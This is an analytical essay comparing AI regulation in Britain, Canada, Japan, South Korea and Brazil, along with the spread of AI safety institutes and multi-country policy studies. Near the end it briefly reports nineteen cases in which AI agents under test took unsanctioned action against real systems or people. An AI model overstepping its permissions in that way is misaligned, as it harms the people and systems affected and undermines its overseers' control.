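Canada's older privacy law is the best institutional explanation for why its government proposed an AI statute first. The law dated from 2000 and let the federal commissioner recommend changes to companies but not fine them. The government had been trying to replace it since 2020, but its first bill died at the 2021 election. When ministers tried again, they were already writing stricter rules for companies and could add AI to the same bill. Britain already had the GDPR's fines and rules on automated decisions. Its ministers also had a data-protection bill in Parliament from July 2022, but they wanted it to loosen the inherited rules, so it was an unlikely place for new duties on AI. The institutions in this explanation existed before either AI plan, but ministers still had a choice, since Champagne could have reformed privacy law without mentioning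 AI.

Brexit made a separate British plan possible, because the EU's AI Act would otherwise have applied. It also gave Conservative ministers a reason to advertise a lighter approach than the EU's. It explains much less about British policy after 2024, when a Labour government with little interest in promoting the benefits of Brexit kept the same arrangement.

Pressure from Washington fits the later delays better. In February 2025, press reports linked the postponement of the British bill to a wish to stay close to the Trump administration. That month Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). AIDA lapsed two weeks before Trump took office, so his policies cannot have directly caused its failure, but they may have discouraged Carney from reviving it.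 In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In June 2026 it moved to block rules that would have made streaming companies help fund Canadian content, which American officials had also criticised.

Dependence on American companies can also be a reason to regulate. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two of its most capable models, which became unavailable worldwide. A peer cited this as a reason for Britain to set its own limits on AI, and within months ministers were seeking new powers. Smith argues instead that Britain is too dependent on American developers to risk discouraging them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The gap between Britain and the EU supports her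 argument, but Britain had no AI statute, so other laws or commercial reasons must account for its 7%.

Many countries face the same dependence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions without a developer at the technical frontier. Outside the EU, none had a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The twenty include countries with very different constitutions, so distinctive features of the British and Canadian parliaments are unlikely to be the main reason neither country has such a duty.

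### Lasting paths and postponed decisions

A policy that stays in place for years may be a path in Levi's sense, which gets harder to reverse over time, or it may last because ministers keep putting off a decision. In the second case, a new law should be about as hard to pass as it was at the start, and ministers will probably keep promising one.

British policy shows both path dependence and postponement. Sector regulators have handled AI in banking, medicine and employment under three prime ministers from two parties, using expertise and legal powers that mostly predate 2023. Replacing them with a single AI regulator would be expensive. For frontier models, there is little to replace, and the government has postponed a decision on regulation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found in November that Britain had no legislative framework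 for these models. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model before release, require incident reports or halt deployment. The government's AI Security Institute can test models only if their developers agree.

The four checks support this division. Britain had alternatives, including the legal duty on regulators that the 2023 white paper held in reserve and a private member's bill for a new AI authority, which the Lords passed in 2024 before an election stopped it. The evidence of feedback since 2023 is weak, because a regulator that has learned to apply principles such as fairness could use the same skills under a statute. Nobody has tried to abolish the sector-based system, so it is unclear how hard that would be. But the government went from rejecting AI amendments to tabling its own in eight months, which suggests that adding rules for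 developers was not very difficult. American pressure explains the delay over frontier models at least as well as the 2023 plan does, but it does not explain why a British bank answers to the Financial Conduct Authority for its lending software.

Canadian ministers also had real alternatives. They could have proposed a stand-alone AI bill or relied on the voluntary code for generative AI that they published in 2023. AIDA never took effect, so it could produce hardly any feedback. Carney's government abandoned it without having to repeal anything or close an office, and a new prime minister with different economic priorities is enough to explain why it did not return.

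The privacy law of 2000 looks more like a lasting path because it has survived two attempts to replace it. But an early election ended one attempt and a prorogation ended the other, and many companies and privacy advocates agreed that the law needed updating. The law's effect has changed mainly through drift, as companies began using personal data to train and run AI systems under rules written before those systems existed.

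## Japan and South Korea: guidance and statute in two similar states

South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI statute in December 2024, and Japan's parliament passed one five months later. Each law covers AI across sectors and provides for a national planning body. But the South Korean law puts binding duties on companies, while the Japanese law relies on their cooperation and has no penalties. Like Britain and Canada, Japan and South Korea are a most-similar pair, and institutionalists would start with the two countries' shared economic history.

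### The developmental state

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson popularised the term "developmental state" in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) to describe a government that makes industrial growth its main aim and steers private companies towards it. His example was Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). After the Second World War, MITI picked industries in which Japan could catch up with the West, controlled companies' access to foreign currency and technology, and helped favoured companies get cheap loans. Retiring officials often took jobs in the industries they had overseen.

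MITI relied heavily on administrative guidance, meaning requests and advice without legal force. In 1965, it asked steelmakers to cut production. Sumitomo Metals refused, but soon gave way when MITI threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal. The guidance worked because MITI controlled imports that the company needed. A 1993 law forbids Japanese officials to punish anyone for declining guidance, so ministries have less leverage than they did in the 1960s.

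South Korea's version was harsher. The military government that seized power in 1961 took over the commercial banks and directed cheap credit to family-controlled conglomerates, the *chaebol*, which had to meet export targets in return.

This history predicts that officials whose agencies were formed around building industries will promote AI before they restrict it. They would fund research and computing first, consult large domestic companies, and keep penalties low while their country is behind. An independent regulator with large fines, set up before the country had much of an AI industry, would be evidence against this prediction.

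The old system has weakened in both countries. Japan gradually opened its markets, and South Korea became a democracy in 1987 and liberalised its financial system after the 1997 crisis. But both governments still spend heavily on catching up. Japan opened a public supercomputer with 6,128 advanced Nvidia chips in January 2025 (Prabhakar and colleagues). South Korea plans to spend 8.6 trillion won (about $5.7 billion) on research into strategic technologies in 2026 (Lee 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). It also planned to offer its 51 million people a free, unlimited chatbot running on Korean models from December 2026 (Kim 2026, *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*).

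### Japan's law of 2025

Most of Japan's 28-article law is about what the government should do. It creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister, and requires it to draft a basic plan for AI. The government has since approved the first plan, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. The law's stated purpose is to work alongside older statutes on science policy and the digital society, which makes it a case of layering. Its official summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, states the aim of making Japan the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI.

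Only one article of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) is mainly about companies. In Japanese Law Translation's English text, businesses should try to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with government measures. But this duty is not binding, because no authority can act against a company that refuses. Under two other articles, the government is to issue guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice.

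If a Japanese employer's hiring program discriminated against women, for example, officials could use this law to study the case, advise the employer and publish their findings. The law would not allow them to fine the employer or stop it from using the program, although the older equal employment law would still apply.

### South Korea's Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both promotes and regulates AI. In the table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 of the 46 articles are in the chapter on technology and industry, and six set out duties for companies. Lawmakers say that 80–90% of the Act is about promotion, according to Lee. That is true only if every article that does not restrict companies counts as promotion.

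The main duties concern "high-impact" AI, systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as hiring, lending, medical devices, energy and transport. A company that provides such a system must manage the system's risks, explain its results as far as technically feasible, protect users, assign people to oversee it and keep records. The company must also make an effort to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, but there is no penalty if it doesn't. Companies that provide generative AI must tell users in advance that they are using AI and label what it produces. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean law bans no uses of AI.

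In South Korea, developers have extra safety duties if a system is state-of-the-art, poses broad risks, and took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. According to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), no Korean model had reached 10²⁶ operations by early 2026.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU's is €35 million, roughly 2,000 times as much. For most duties, the Ministry of Science and ICT can fine a company only after it has ignored an order to correct the problem. The ministry has also deferred most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency.

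The ministry's guidelines then narrowed the law. Park illustrates this with a hiring program that one company develops, a second resells and a third uses to choose among applicants. The EU's Act puts duties on the developer and the employer to protect the applicant. Under the Korean guidelines, the developer and the reseller must protect the "user", meaning the employer. The guidelines also count hiring programs as high-impact only if they are fully automated, so a program that ranks applicants for a manager to choose from would probably fall outside the main duties. The ministry said that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify as high-impact.

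Park is a law professor who advised the ministry against the EU's approach in 2021 and later helped prepare proposals for amending the Act, and so is hardly neutral. But the ministry's own statement supports the claim that the guidelines left little in the high-impact category. The guidelines do not bind courts, which could still widen the category again.

### The two regimes in 2026

| | Japan | South Korea |
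|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | None in the AI law | Yes, with fines of up to 30 million won |
| Scope | All AI, mostly as a subject of government policy | High-impact AI, generative AI and the largest models |
| Enforcer | None; the cabinet's headquarters coordinates policy | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Start | June 2025, with the planning chapters by September | January 2026, with most fines deferred until at least January 2027 |

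The laws differ most in whether they bind companies, but the grace period greatly reduced that difference in practice. South Korean officials spent much of 2026 explaining the Act. Their help desk received 172 inquiries in its first ten days, according to Digital Today, and more than half of the 94 online questions were about transparency duties such as labelling. In July, amendments took effect requiring public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, while companies were still unsure what counted as high-impact, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) reports that in August the government added national ethics principles that have no legal force. From March 2027 a new exception will let developers use personal data to build AI, subject to review by the privacy regulator, according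 to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야*.

The scandal over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 shows how little either country's AI law could do about a serious abuse. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that offers Grok, to improve its safeguards, the kind of request Japan's AI law envisages. The Stimson Center's review of South Korea's Act points out that the Act could only have required xAI to label such images and fined it for failing to do so. A separate South Korean law on sexual violence is much tougher and punishes making explicit deepfakes for distribution with up to five years in prison.

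### A telecoms regulator and a human-rights commission

Park attributes much of South Korea's choice to the ministry that promoted the law. The Ministry of Science and ICT came from a merger of a science ministry and a communications ministry, and AI policy went to the communications officials, who had already extended telecoms law from phone companies to internet services and digital platforms. A general AI statute would give them some authority over every industry when other ministries also wanted to regulate AI. Telecoms regulators are used to protecting subscribers from powerful carriers, which may be why the Act protects "users" and has few provisions for other people affected by AI.

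The ministry's history and powers are documented and predate the law, so this is a good institutional explanation. The ministry's motives are less certain. Park's account of them relies partly on personal involvement and officials' informal remarks, and Park accepts that the officials were also under public pressure to act quickly.

The number of AI bills in the National Assembly is weaker evidence of fierce competition between parties than it appears. Legislators introduced 11 in the 2020–2024 Assembly and 19 in the next one, but the ministry had drafted a law before the first 11 appeared. South Korean ministries often leave it to legislators to introduce bills, because government bills require public notice and an impact assessment. The Assembly merged the 19 bills into one. It passed with overwhelming support from both main parties, only weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared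 martial law, according to Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

The ministry still had to win over progressive legislators and citizens' groups. It had wanted the law to state that companies could introduce AI first and the government would regulate later. Citizens' groups objected, and in 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended deleting the principle. The bill lapsed in 2024, and the next Assembly removed the principle before passing the law. Park calls the result logrolling, a trade in which each side gets something it wants. Industry got subsidies and support, and the citizens' groups got some duties on companies, though fewer than they had asked for.

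Japan has no national human-rights commission to raise such objections. The Liberal Democratic Party has governed for all but about four years since 1955, and ministries usually settle disputes with the governing party before a bill reaches parliament. Outsiders therefore have fewer opportunities to add duties to a bill. Officials are also used to companies following administrative guidance, which gives them another reason to do without penalties.

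Long single-party rule does not explain the law's content, however. The governing coalition lost its lower-house majority in October 2024, so it needed opposition help to pass the AI law. In early 2024, the government had signalled a preference for strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That February, a Liberal Democratic Party project team drafted a law with binding duties for developers of the most capable models and penalties for breaching those duties. The party later supported voluntary cooperation instead.

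### Foreign models and domestic companies

South Korea borrowed its overall structure from the EU, although it had no single market to harmonize. It took the term "high-impact" partly from Canada's AIDA. Isomorphism alone does not explain this borrowing, since Japanese officials knew the European law just as well. The EU model had more influence in South Korea because citizens' groups were demanding a similar law and a ministry saw an advantage in writing one.

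Business interests do not explain the difference between the two laws well. South Korea has unusually strong domestic internet companies. Naver had about 63% of the country's search market in 2025, against Google's 30%, and Kakao dominates messaging. Japan relies much more on Google for search. Yet South Korea has the stricter law, which would not be the case if strong domestic companies always got lighter rules. Naver and Kakao wanted the Act's support for industry but worried about its duties, so they had reasons both to back the bill and to soften it.

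Companies probably had more influence on how the ministry applied the Act. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply. American companies also lobbied, and Park reports that the government took their views seriously because of the alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes. Amazon Web Services later praised South Korea's emphasis on guidance in the first year as a reference for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*).

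The ministry's jurisdiction, the human-rights commission, the procedures for introducing bills and the practice of administrative guidance are institutions in the usual political-science sense. Only the sociological school counts imitation of the EU as institutional. Naver's strength and the coalition's lost majority are not institutions, though institutions affect how much both matter.

### What the common legacy explains

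Japan and South Korea share a developmental legacy, so that legacy cannot by itself explain why only one of them has binding duties. It better explains the similarities, since both laws put the head of government in charge of a national AI plan and treat AI mainly as an industry to build. Light penalties are less distinctive, since Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped in twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. South Korea is also not lenient towards technology companies in general. In August 2025 its privacy regulator fined SK Telecom about 135 billion won over a data leak, roughly 4,500 times the maximum fine under the country's AI Act. A defender of the developmental-state explanation could reply that such governments protect new industries and have less reason to spare an established phone company.

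Both countries had alternatives, which is the first of the four checks. Japan's governing party had drafted a stricter law, and South Korea could have left AI to each sector's regulators, as Park recommended.

The South Korean ministry provides some evidence of feedback, since it used its authority over telecoms to gain authority over the internet and then AI. Feedback is hard to find among companies, few of which had prepared for the Act before it took effect. Japan's law gives companies almost nothing to adapt to, so companies would lose little if parliament replaced it.

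South Korea's law has also been easier to soften than to postpone. In April 2025 a legislator proposed delaying enforcement for three years, but the bill failed to win support in committee. The ministry then achieved part of the same effect without a vote, through the grace period and the guidelines. Its interpretation of "user" is close to conversion, because it turned rules modelled on protecting citizens into protection for business customers. These changes are weak evidence for path dependence in Levi's sense, since officials altered much of the law's effect before companies had adapted to it.

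Rivalry between states is the main alternative explanation for what the laws share. South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and Japan's law cites international competitiveness and national security. Any government that believed it was behind the United States and China might put promotion first, whatever its ministries did in the 1960s. Evidence that officials were reusing the old methods, such as cheap credit in return for meeting targets, would support the developmental-state explanation. Public supercomputers and research grants are weak evidence for it, because Britain and Canada fund them too.

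## What crossed borders: Brazil's AI bill and the AI safety institutes

South Korean lawmakers took much of the structure of their AI statute from the EU. Brazil's Senate did the same in December 2024, when it passed a bill that sorts AI systems by risk. AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models, spread from London and Washington. Several governments set them up after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Sociological institutionalists predict this kind of growing similarity. But states can become alike for different reasons, and two countries with the same kind of law or agency may use it very differently.

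### How a rule travels

DiMaggio and Powell identified three sources of isomorphism: coercion, imitation and professional norms. The EU uses coercion when it requires candidate countries to adopt its laws. Professional norms spread through people, such as lawyers who read the same journals and recommend similar rules to different governments.

Anu Bradford's "Brussels effect" works through the market instead. A company must follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product. This is the de facto Brussels effect. The company bears a cost that its local competitors in other countries do not, so it has a reason to ask those countries' governments to adopt the same rules. If they do, the result is a de jure Brussels effect.

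Suppose it would cost a company €2 million a year in paperwork and lost sales to sell its EU version in Brazil. If maintaining a separate Brazilian version costs €5 million a year, the company will sell the EU version in both places. At €1 million, it will keep two versions, and Brazilians will see no change. Bradford calls a product "non-divisible" when separate versions are impractical or too expensive. She also expects the effect only where the EU market is too large to abandon, the EU's rules are strict, its regulators are capable, and companies cannot escape the rules by moving elsewhere.

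Under Bradford's mechanism, companies comply first and then support similar laws abroad. If officials or jurists copy a foreign law before any company has complied with it, imitation or professional norms are a better explanation. Coercion requires an identifiable threat or reward.

### A forecast and a reply

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively forecast that parts of the AI Act, then still a proposal, would have both effects. They thought companies would sell EU-compliant medical devices and some worker-management systems outside the EU, but were less confident about credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. They also expected other governments to adopt some EU-inspired rules. Governments might consider the EU law a good blueprint, encounter it in international negotiations, face EU trade conditions,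 or find it cheaper to adopt because companies already complied. Only the last of these reasons is Bradford's market mechanism, so a foreign law that resembles the AI Act could confirm their forecast but not her theory.

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum (2025) argues that the AI Act's influence abroad fits mutual learning better than the Brussels effect. Crum draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which separate jurisdictions try their own solutions to an uncertain problem, watch one another's results and copy selectively. One reason for this view is that many AI applications are divisible, meaning that companies can adapt them to each country. Another is that the Act mostly prescribes procedures, leaves the standards for later and splits supervision between national authorities and the Commission. Crum doubts that other countries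 will copy such an open-ended arrangement whole, though they may well copy its bans.

The two studies disagree less than this suggests, since Siegmann and Anderljung forecast the spread of only parts of the Act. Crum assesses what is likely rather than measuring what other governments have done. Mutual learning is hard to refute, because it is consistent with countries either converging on what works or remaining different. Its distinctive prediction is that governments study a policy's results before copying it, and that the EU also learns from others.

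Whether AI systems are divisible, so that a company can follow EU rules only in Europe, remains in dispute. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. They also report the opposite argument, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a company that has signed the code would have to pay for a separate model to avoid them elsewhere. The first argument seems right for hiring programs and the second for the largest models. There is little evidence yet on high-risk systems, because the EU postponed the duties that apply to them until December 2027 or later.

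### Brazil's bill from the jurists to the Chamber

Before Brazil borrowed from Europe, its lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, passed a short AI bill in 2021 that mainly listed principles. The Senate did not adopt it and in 2022 appointed a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement. Laura Schertel Mendes, a data-protection scholar with a doctorate from Berlin, was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the report. The commission finished its draft that December, and a commentary on the Brazilian site RedeGN described it as strongly inspired by the EU's proposal.

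Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft in May 2023 as Bill 2338. A temporary committee took it up, and Brazil's industry confederation, Google and Meta resisted it, according to Brasil de Fato. Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments before the parties reached a deal. The committee then approved the text in a symbolic vote, without recording individual positions, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024.

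The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. A special committee held twelve public hearings between May and September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In early June 2026, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, was aiming for a final vote by the end of that month (PB Agora, *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho*, 2026). Days later he postponed it because he wanted talks with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Senate makes the final decision on changes to a bill that began there, so deputies had good reason to negotiate in advance. In July the Chamber postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

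On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It had not become law by early December.

### What the senators kept and what they changed

| Subject | EU AI Act | Brazilian Senate's text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Prohibited and high-risk uses | "Excessive" and high risk |
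| Bans | Include social scoring, harmful manipulation and most live facial recognition by police | Similar, plus autonomous weapons and systems that enable child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk uses | Include hiring, education, essential services and justice | Similar, plus self-driving vehicles |
| Main check | Conformity assessment and CE mark | Algorithmic impact assessment |
| Rights of people affected by high-risk AI | Explanation of some decisions | Explanation, a right to contest, and human review |
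| Copyright | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Payment to rights holders for commercial training |
| Enforcers | Market-surveillance authorities and the AI Office | Data-protection authority, coordinating sector regulators |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of world turnover, whichever is greater | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million (about $10 million) per violation |

The bill's risk categories and most of its bans are close to the European ones, but not every similarity comes from borrowing. The bill also bans systems that enable child sexual abuse material. The EU added a comparable ban only in 2026, eighteen months after the Brazilian Senate's vote, in response to the scandal over Grok.

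Much of the rest comes from Brazil's general data-protection law of 2018, which resembles the GDPR. The bill sets the same ceiling on fines as the 2018 law. That law already let people request a review of automated decisions, although President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a requirement that a human carry it out. Brazil has no CE mark, so the senators used an impact assessment similar to those in data-protection law. They also chose the data-protection authority, the ANPD, to coordinate enforcement, which is an example of the feedback Pierson describes. The ANPD had argued for this role in papers it published in 2023, and in 2024 it temporarily stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' personal data.

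The constitution also affected the bill, because only the president may propose laws that create federal agencies or give them new functions. For this reason, in 2018 President Michel Temer vetoed the clauses that would have created the ANPD, then created it himself by provisional measure. The same rule applied to the AI bill, so the government sent Congress a companion bill to set up the national system of AI regulators. The business newspaper Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) mentions the companion bill in an article critical of the main bill.

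Other changes look like the work of organised interests. Senators removed social-media algorithms from the high-risk list to win over the opposition, a change that also suited Google and Meta. Musicians, publishers and journalists obtained the right to payment and have kept defending it. At a hearing in August 2026, experts and officials asked for journalism and copyright to be protected, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). One speaker, Sérgio Branco of a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, warned against letting the requirements discourage companies from developing models in Brazil.

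### Why Brazil borrowed

Bradford's market mechanism does not explain the Brazilian draft. The jurists finished it about twenty months before the AI Act entered into force, so no company yet had to comply with the Act. Google and Meta, which operate in both markets, then resisted the bill, although the mechanism predicts that such companies will ask for European rules abroad. Coercion doesn't explain the draft well either, because the AI Act offers other countries no reward comparable to an adequacy decision under EU data-protection law.

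Professional norms are a better explanation, given who drafted the bill. Imitation probably contributed too, since the EU proposal was the most detailed model available. Crum's mutual learning fits less well at this stage because the EU had no results to learn from. Brazilian deputies have since been able to watch the EU postpone its own duties, and if they cite that experience when they amend the bill, it will support Crum's account.

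The four checks give a mixed result. The 2021 bill shows that Brazil had a real alternative, and the ANPD provides some evidence of feedback. Nobody can say whether reversal would be difficult, because the bill is not yet law. Outside pressure is a plausible rival explanation for the delay, though the evidence comes from a different bill. *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure* (Silva, 2026) reports that the government paused a plan to expand the competition authority's powers over large technology companies after American tariff threats, opposition manoeuvres and industry lobbying. The election and the need for agreement with the Senate can explain the AI bill's delay without foreign pressure.

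Meanwhile, deputies are adding to older law. In June 2026 the Chamber's science committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, including human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The same committee backed an amendment to Brazil's internet law that would apply data-protection rules to data used by AI systems, as Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reports. If the general statute keeps stalling, Brazil could regulate AI by layering, and its rules would resemble the EU's much less.

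### The institutes after Bletchley

Britain and the United States both announced their institutes around the Bletchley summit. Other governments followed quickly, but put theirs in different places.

| Country | Launch or announcement | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Science and technology department |
| United States | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
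| Japan | February 2024 | An IT promotion agency under the economy ministry |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A state electronics research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry department |

The institutes' budgets differed. Britain's institute grew out of a task force to which the government had committed £100 million. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years. These figures cover different periods, but Britain clearly started with the most money. None of the six could force a company to hand over a model or stop its release. The EU's AI Office, which joined their international network in 2024, is the exception because it is part of the Commission and can use the Commission's powers under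 the AI Act.

Imitation is a likely cause of this spread, because the newcomers took the name as well as the idea, and Australia and Kenya joined the network before they had institutes of their own. Specialists also moved between companies, universities and the new bodies, which carried out joint tests. But governments faced the same models and lacked the same expertise, so some would probably have set up testing bodies without a British example. No one compelled governments to join, and the Brussels effect cannot explain the spread because the institutes imposed no rules for companies to apply worldwide. The choice of host fits historical institutionalism better than the spread does, since each government used a department, laboratory or university it already had.

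In 2025 the founders, Britain and the United States, dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would remain the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, but would also assess foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The American change followed a change of president, whereas the British one came from a Labour government seven months after it took office, within days of the Paris summit at which Vice President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation of AI. A plausible reason is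 that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, although British officials had worked on security risks from the start.

Other governments did not simply copy the new names. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain had dropped that name. The institutes' international network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

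Both founding countries still had bodies testing AI models in 2026. The American centre had new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Schwab and colleagues report that in July the British institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Burnham disbanded the institute's parent department that summer.

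### Same form, different practice

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea of decoupling in 1977. They argued that organisations often adopt a structure because others expect it, while their daily work continues much as before. A state decouples when it adopts a common form, such as a human-rights treaty or a regulator, without the practice the form implies. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In one, an organisation does not carry out its policy. In the other, it carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose.

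The first version does not fit the British institute, which does the testing its founders promised. The second is a more serious possibility. Tests are supposed to make AI safer, but the institute cannot act on a bad result unless a company or another authority cooperates. Schwab and colleagues found the same problem in almost every evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions. They also found that eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in all four areas they studied, from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only five had more than one in each. These findings are consistent with decoupling, but a lack of legal power does not prove it. Voluntary testing may still lead a developer to fix a model before release, and companies do not always publish what they changed.

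The institutes also differ in practice. Japan's has published evaluation guides, Singapore's is based in university research, and Britain's tests the most capable models directly. This is decoupling in a loose sense, because institutes with the same name do different work. To show that an institute is mainly ceremonial, a researcher would need evidence of its staff numbers, its access to models and decisions that its findings changed. The renamings of 2025 were partly the reverse of decoupling, since the founders changed the form and kept much of the practice.

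Brazil's bill cannot show decoupling until it becomes law and officials have had time to enforce it. The 2018 data-protection law shows the risk of judging too early. Its penalties did not apply until August 2021, and the ANPD imposed its first fine, of R$14,400 on a small telemarketing company, in July 2023. An observer in 2022 could have called the law an empty copy of the GDPR, but in 2024 the ANPD made Meta change its plans.

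## Studies that compare many countries

Two countries, such as Britain and Canada, are too few to show which explanation of their AI policies is right, but nobody can follow the drafting of laws in fifty countries. Researchers who compare many countries therefore mostly count or score documents. Some studies describe how AI policies vary, and others try to explain why.

### What governments said they would do

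In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) examined the AI strategies that 22 countries and the EU had issued by the end of 2020. They identified 1,829 measures, such as a research programme, a planned law or an ethics council, and coded each by type. About half were financial, mostly public investment, and only 158 were direct regulation.

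They then scored each strategy from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched each of four ideal types of state. An entrepreneurial state develops and invests in AI itself, while a market-oriented state leaves development to companies and offers them incentives. A regulatory state controls risks by law, while a self-regulation-promoting state encourages companies to control risks themselves.

Ten strategies resembled both the entrepreneurial and the regulatory state, although public debate often treats promoting AI and regulating it as alternatives. China's strategy scored 0.71 and 0.75 on these types, and Germany's 0.75 and 0.63. Six strategies, including the American one, combined the other two types, though the American scores were lower (0.58 and 0.57). The main division was therefore between governments that planned to do a lot and governments that planned to leave more to companies. About a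 fifth of all measures mentioned responsible development of AI, and this share was largely unrelated to the type of state.

These scores depend on the mix of measures in a document, and every measure counts equally, so a statute that binds a whole industry has the same weight as a programming contest. Djeffal and colleagues also warn that the results may show how governments see themselves, and they give the United States as their example.

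In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers tested the common idea that countries follow an American, a European or a Chinese model. They scored the text of the latest strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then used a clustering procedure to group strategies with similar scores.

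| Emphasis of the cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Ethics and regulation | Canada, France, Germany, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth, with climate and data | Australia, Brazil, Britain, Italy, Sweden, United States |
| Economy and public services | China, Estonia, India, Japan, Singapore |
| Little emphasis on any theme | Cyprus, Finland, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

None of the three models has a cluster to itself, and EU members appear in all four clusters. Britain and Canada are in different clusters, as are Japan and South Korea. In each pair, the country that went further towards a statute with binding duties is in the ethics and regulation cluster. But the clusters are an unreliable guide to legislation, because Brazil is in the same cluster as the United States even though Brazil's Senate passed a bill that borrowed heavily from the EU.

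These results may not be very stable either. Antoine and Chalmers placed the United States using its 2025 AI Action Plan, and say that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed it differently. Their results also differ from those of Djeffal and colleagues, who found that France and Germany had very different strategies and that Finland's was strongly entrepreneurial. Some governments had written new strategies in the meantime, but the two studies also used different categories. A country's "model" seems to depend a good deal on which document researchers pick and what they count.

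### Six arrangements in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues avoided some of these problems by coding individual provisions on general-purpose AI and recording whether each was binding. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, so readers can tell a country with no rule from one that nobody checked. They examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions and found six recurring arrangements.

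| Arrangement | Clearest examples |
|---|---|
| General AI statute with detailed rules made under it | South Korea |
| Binding rules inherited from the EU | France, Germany |
| Many guidelines and sector laws, no general statute | Britain, Australia |
| National strategy, with a general statute still pending | Kenya, and partly Brazil |
| Binding rules for some sectors, guidance for the rest | Taiwan, United Arab Emirates |
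| A proposed bill and nothing in force | Chile, Nigeria |

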